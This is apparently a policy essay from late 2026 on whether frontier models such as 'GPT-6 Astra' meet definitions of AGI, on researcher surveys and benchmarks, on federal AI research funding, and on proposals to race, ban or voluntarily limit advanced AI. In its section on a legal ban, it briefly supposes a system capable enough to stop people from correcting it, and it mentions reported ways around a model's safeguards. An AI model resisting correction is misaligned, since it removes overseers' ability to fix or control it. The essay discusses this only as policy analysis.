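The closest any frontier lab has come to declaring that it had reached AGI was on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said outright in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's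 Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, but Nvidia's main business is selling chips, and Huang does not run a frontier lab.

OpenAI's evidence does not show that Astra meets the Charter's definition. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% on a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Neither figure has a human score beside it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

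### What researchers expected

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have asked machine-learning researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". The 2016 results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

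| Survey year | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 on this question | 2027 | 2047 |

The 2016 answers support the council's forecast of "at least decades" better than the survey it cited does, but only as a central estimate, because these researchers also saw a 10% chance within about nine years.

The early successes of language models hardly moved opinion. In a separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a small group who had also answered in 2016 pushed their 50% date back from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The large shift came after the release of ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date in the surveys by Grace and colleagues for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Dates also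 depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two answers suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

By 2025 the labs and many academics disagreed openly. Amodei had said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, while Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered a question about scaling up current approaches, 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

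### How fast the models improved

Models kept improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. No score on the index represents human ability, so it can show how fast models are improving but not how close they are to general AI.

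METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does use a human yardstick. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The probability that a model succeeds falls as tasks get longer, roughly as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

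A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of one-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean that it can replace an engineer for an hour. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks than it has. Performance also drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, already had few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

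These results are evidence against the view of the 76%, but they do not refute it. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, in its largest run so far. It also credits advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so scale was only part of the cause. The respondents doubted that such methods would lead to general AI, and a high score on software tasks cannot establish that they will.

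### A score for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure generality directly. They defined AGI as an AI that thinks at least as flexibly and skilfully as a well-educated adult. They based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how human mental abilities correlate. The test covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

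| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage are the most informative result. This domain covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or applying a user's correction from last week. In retrieval, a separate domain, both models lost all four points available for not making things up. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra and its rivals have no comparable score there.

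Because the total is a simple average, strength in one domain can hide a complete failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to correct this weakness. A model with zero in memory storage and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, whereas a geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, would give it zero. The weights are also debatable. Planning, one of the 2016 plan's six domains, is worth one point in a hundred, and creativity has no domain of its own. A deeper problem is that the theory describes how abilities cluster in people, and they may not cluster the same way in a neural network.

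The main strength of the framework from Hendrycks and colleagues is that psychologists defined its domains before people were arguing about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework for this because a developer cannot pass by choosing favourable tests. The paper also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, and that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

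### The 2016 definition applied to the models of 2026

The goal in the 2016 plan was AI as flexible as humans in learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning. Models have clearly reached that goal in language. GPT-5 already earned full marks for reading and writing, and Astra can find specific passages in texts of up to a million tokens with 96% accuracy.

**Reasoning** is nearly as clear. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, and it has contributed to new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra then helped to bring it down to 186, as OpenAI reports on the launch page. (The twin prime conjecture puts it at 2.)

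**Creativity** is harder to judge. In a second result, on unusually large gaps between primes, Astra improved a term in the known bound that no mathematician had improved in over 80 years. This is creativity in a field where a proof can settle whether an answer is right, so it is little guide to originality in fiction or music, where quality has no comparable test.

**Perception** has improved from a low base. GPT-5 earned four of ten points for vision. Astra correctly locates items on crowded computer screens 93% of the time. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, it scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's previous model. The screen and transcription tests do not measure how well a model would follow events in a busy room.

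The best evidence for planning and transfer comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the aim. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The best AI model at launch scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

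Astra also wrote notes in a compact code of its own, recording objects, rules and planned moves. It now builds explanatory models of the kind the task force had expected from a third wave of AI, at least for small worlds with fixed rules, although it developed from the second wave. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not claim that Astra meets that standard, partly because the games are much tidier than the real world.

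The models fall furthest short in **learning**, both from experience and from people. Astra learns quickly within a task, but its parameters do not change as it works. In OpenAI's coding tool it can keep notes and search its earlier work, which helps with long projects. But a person who practises a job for a year gets better at it in ways that notes do not capture. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme took on this problem in 2018, and labs still mostly work around it.

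The models of December 2026 fit the plan's loose description of general AI in most of its domains, with learning the main exception. They do not meet the companion report's stricter test, which requires a system to be at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

### The housecleaning robot

The first of the 2016 milestones was a single system that could handle many loosely structured tasks, and researchers have reached it for work on a computer. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return from a wage statement. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Astra does this largely by operating ordinary software through the screen, so developers need not build a special connection for each program.

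The council's example, however, was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housework, and robots have advanced more slowly. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a model that could direct a robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with remote human operators available to guide it through chores it could not do alone. Both are real progress, but neither meets the council's standard. Newer definitions have dropped the physical requirement. Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". This makes software easier to judge, but a system could now qualify as AGI without being able to do housework.

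### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, whether or not anyone can reach it. They object first that people who mean different things by the word appear to share an aim, and so never argue about which aim is worth having. They also argue that a vague goal makes for weak science, because no experiment can refute a claim that nobody has stated precisely. Researchers often praise "generality", for example, without specifying whether they mean the variety of tasks, the variety of data, success on unfamiliar problems or something else.

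Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to how the field's goals are chosen, and by whom. They argue that defining AGI by economic value looks technical but involves a judgement about what matters. Goals can also gain support through incentives and luck rather than good reasons, as when the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems. And because AGI projects need enormous amounts of computation, a few companies end up setting the direction for everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field must have one overall aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

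They take seriously the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements that other accounts treat as one, and concede that such work might succeed. But they argue that people value AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. Brockman's phrase "spiritual concept" supports the last point.

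A stronger reply is that, since 2020, researchers who pursued generality have produced models useful for translation, programming, mathematics and office work, without having to choose those uses beforehand. A field that had divided its computation evenly among specific goals might well have missed this. The proposed replacement is also open to its proposers' own objection, since people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The record since 2020 justifies research into general methods. It does much less to justify AGI as a goal, because the labs have not agreed on what counts as AGI, and the company that came closest to announcing it had achieved AGI did not check this against its own definition.

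## 2025 and 2026: what the federal government funds, and who wants the work stopped

While the labs argued over what counts as general AI, the federal government began rewriting its research plan, and the discussion no longer included general AI. In April 2025 NITRD, the federal computing research office, asked the public in the Federal Register how to rewrite the 2023 update for the next three to five years. NITRD kept the 2016 premise that public money should go to areas industry is unlikely to address. It cited as evidence neural networks and reinforcement learning, which began as government-funded research before companies could sell them.

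NITRD suggested a dozen possible priorities. General AI was not among them, but some were close to it, such as architectures "beyond deep learning" and systems that can reason and adapt in changing environments. The shorter horizon may partly explain the omission, since the 2016 plan treated general AI as a long-term topic.

The request drew 350 comments, of which 333 were responsive, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wanted the government to concentrate on making existing AI useful. In ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, it complained that the 2023 update was mostly about preventing harm, and argued that making AI safer does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it. It asked for two kinds of research:

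- **How design choices affect results.** The Veterans Health Administration was trying out a tool that gives diabetic veterans health information. Engineers know many ways to make such a tool more reliable, but little research shows which of them matter most.
- **How to produce more and better data.** ITIF cited an estimate that developers could use up the supply of high-quality public web text between 2026 and 2032. It wanted studies of how to mix real data safely with data that AI models generate.

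Although ITIF did not ask for research towards general AI, its second request is relevant to it, because the scaling laws are based on the assumption that a model has enough text. Both requests fit the public-goods argument, since every developer could use the results.

### A promised plan

In July 2025 the White House promised a new research plan in its *2025 AI Action Plan*. It reasoned that future breakthroughs might change the field as much as large language models had, so it called for theoretical, computational and experimental research into new approaches. No other recent policy comes as close to the paragraph in the 2016 strategic plan, but the White House did not name general AI as a goal.

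The new research plan does not seem to have appeared, so the 2023 update appears to be the latest version. In early December 2026, the ten latest items on the White House science office's news page, which went back to May, did not include the new plan. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reported in August that the office had yet to release a promised detailed AI strategy, but the promise came from a separate national security document and may not refer to the research plan.

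The national security strategy of August 2026 lists 12 critical subfields of AI, according to The Next Web. The list includes foundation models, planning and reasoning, and continual learning, where the models of 2026 are weakest. It does not include general AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual budget report, says agencies are investing in perception, representation, learning, planning and reasoning. Four of these were among the six domains in the 2016 definition of general AI. So agencies are still paying for research on the parts of general AI, without a stated aim of combining them in one system.

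### Using AI for research

The largest current programme, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to do science. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy is building its shared platform of data, computing power and AI tools. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and 278 selected projects (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The programme had received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

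Accounts differ on what the $5 billion covers. The White House describes it as commitments from more than 15 agencies. Mark Skinner of SSTI, an organisation that follows science funding, wrote that the Energy Department's 278 awards alone would share up to $5 billion. Not all of it is extra money for science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

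The mission's goals are mostly outside AI. Researchers will train models on data from hundreds of rare childhood cancers, analyse more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, and speed up the design of nuclear weapon components. If the cancer project succeeds, doctors will know more about what drives these tumours, but the models could still be narrow AI by the 2016 definition, useful only for studying tumours. A project to develop general AI would succeed only if a system became able to learn or do a wider range of things.

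Some projects do both. A laboratory that runs its own experiments has to plan them and learn from the results, so work on one might improve those abilities elsewhere. Another challenge combines "frontier AI" with data from chip factories to design more efficient chips, including chips for AI. In projects like this one, the government can adapt companies' existing general models to a specialist task.

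NSF pays for more research on AI itself. It says on its web page *Super Intelligence* that it invests over $700 million a year in fundamental AI research, AI for other sciences, and research on AI's economic and social effects. Its 2026 budget request lists lower annual totals of about $636 million and $655 million, and the council's supplement counts about $550 million for 2024 in its AI category. The agencies probably define AI research differently. None of these figures shows how much goes to general methods.

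NSF also runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It addresses a problem the council raised in 2023, that researchers without computing power cannot compete, but it does not enable a university to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

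### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The new term therefore applies to any system that meets that definition, including a spam filter.

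The change at NSF shows that the name given to research is a poor guide to its content. The agency now says it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", when researchers had barely begun to build narrow AI. On the same page, the link labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". NSF says it is updating its communications as the order directed, and does not present the new term as a new goal.

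The renaming makes the policy debate harder to follow. The White House website now lists "Lead the World in SI" among the president's top priorities. In the same month as the order, two members of Congress proposed to ban superintelligence, using the word in something close to its older sense. The two sides do disagree, but less than they appear to, because the White House uses its term for all AI.

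### Public and private money

The 2016 case for public funding assumed that companies would underinvest in basic AI research. Federal spending has grown since then, but far more money has come from private sources. The table includes Anthropic's stock market listing, which the Associated Press reported in November 2026 as the largest on record.

| Item | Billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
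| Federal AI research, 2015 | 1.1 | Unclassified AI-related R&D |
| Federal AI budget category, fiscal 2024 | 2.24 | Actual |
| Federal AI budget category, fiscal 2025 | 2.36 | Estimate |
| Federal AI budget category, fiscal 2026 | 1.83 | Request |
| All federal AI R&D, fiscal 2026 | 2.8 | Request |
| Genesis Mission, July 2026 | over 5 | Commitments by several agencies |
| Anthropic's public offering, November 2026 | about 81 | One sale of shares |

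The council's supplement gives both 2026 figures. The larger one probably includes AI work that agencies count under other headings, such as robotics. It is about two and a half times the 2015 total, not adjusted for inflation. But for the AI category alone, the administration requested 22% less than the 2025 estimate. Both 2026 figures are requests, so actual spending may differ.

Anthropic's offering was over 70 times the federal figure for 2015 and nearly 30 times the request for 2026. But each federal figure covers a single year of research, whereas Anthropic can spend the proceeds on anything, including data centres, salaries and marketing, over any number of years. The offering is therefore better evidence of what investors will pay for than of what companies spend on research.

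Computing costs are a rougher but closer comparison. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost over $3 billion, more than the whole federal request for AI research. The training run itself cost less than that, because OpenAI can use the chips for years and for other work. The federal total also leaves out spending that agencies do not class as R&D, such as the $4.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure, which Congress had yet to approve in August 2026.

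Even with these caveats, the premise that industry would leave general AI to the government was wrong. Companies could sell each generation of models along the way, so investors did not have to wait decades for a return. A language model that falls well short of general AI can still write software, and the income and investment it attracts help to pay for the next model.

### What companies may still neglect

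The public-goods argument is more likely to hold for theory, evaluation and safety research. A theorem about how neural networks learn helps a company's competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Companies also have reason to choose tests that make their own models look good. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its makers and customers, so the makers have too little incentive to prevent it.

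The government does some of this work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute also made a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. Buyers would have reason to distrust the results if an American company tested its rivals. In February 2026, two senators from each party introduced a bill to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools and to support research (U.S. Senate, 2026).

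However, private groups also work in these areas. OpenAI and DeepMind published their scaling laws, which rivals could use to plan their own training runs. The nonprofits METR and ARC Prize run some of the best tests of general ability. Publicly funded evaluation also has to influence decisions to be worth its cost, and the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the federal centre's results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

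There is a good case for public spending on AI evaluation and safety research, but the federal budget offers little evidence that the government has made it a priority. The council says its AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", and its focus areas include making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer. But NIST, which houses the evaluation centre, accounts for only $47.8 million of the 2026 request, less than 3% of the AI category. Other agencies may fund evaluation and safety under broader headings, but the published totals do not list that spending separately.

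### A public programme to build it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The best argument for one is that general AI might give the first country to build it a lasting military and economic lead. If so, the harm from coming second could far outweigh the cost of the programme, and the country could not undo it by spending more later.

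Private investment has weakened the financial part of this case, because companies are already paying for the race. Security is a better reason, because a government could guard a model against foreign spies more closely than most companies can, and decide who may use it. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology. But a declared race would give China a reason to speed up and pressure both countries to skip safety checks, and winning would be worth little if nobody could control the resulting model.

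The administration wrote in the Action Plan that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but it has not adopted the commission's programme and leaves most of the work to companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, placed the Genesis Mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations", but the mission's purpose is scientific discovery.

### A ban by law

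Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The case for a ban is that a mistake could be impossible to undo. Engineers usually make technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. That method fails if a system is capable enough to stop people from correcting it, so engineers would need to know the system was safe before building it. No lab has a method that can establish this. Voluntary restraint is unreliable because a company that stops may lose to one that doesn't, whereas a law would bind every American company at once.

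In March 2026, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the company's Mythos system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions whom the Wilson Center cites. In June the administration considered the model dangerous enough to limit foreigners' access temporarily, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The restriction supports the claim that powerful models can be too risky to release freely. It is weaker evidence that people could lose control of one, because the reported problem was misuse.

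Opponents of the bill have a strong argument about definitions. The magazine *Reason* wrote in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The labs cannot agree on what counts as AGI, and a vague term is more harmful in a criminal law than in a mission statement. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The 2016 task force had singled this out as a safety problem. It is easier to define than AGI, but regulators would still have to decide how much help from AI a human research team may use.

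A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The Next Web cites Chinese models' share of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as 41%. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the danger would remain and the United States would have less influence over it. Supporters of a ban therefore need an agreement with China and some way to check that both sides keep it.

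### Voluntary limits

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On the same day as the renaming order, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

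The accord's advantage is speed, since the companies are due to have auditors in place three months after signing, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law and its rules could already be outdated. Officials can also revise a voluntary standard as they learn what works. But companies can abandon commitments that the law does not enforce, and they are most likely to do so when a commitment threatens their lead. And while safety teams and auditors make development more careful, they don't set a point at which it must stop.

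Anthropic has gone further by itself, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making the model pursue the goals its developers intend). Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

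The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate covers only lost time, so the delay could still be worthwhile if six weeks of extra work produce a safer model or if other companies follow. But a company that waits alone loses time to produce a benefit that its competitors share, as happens with basic research.
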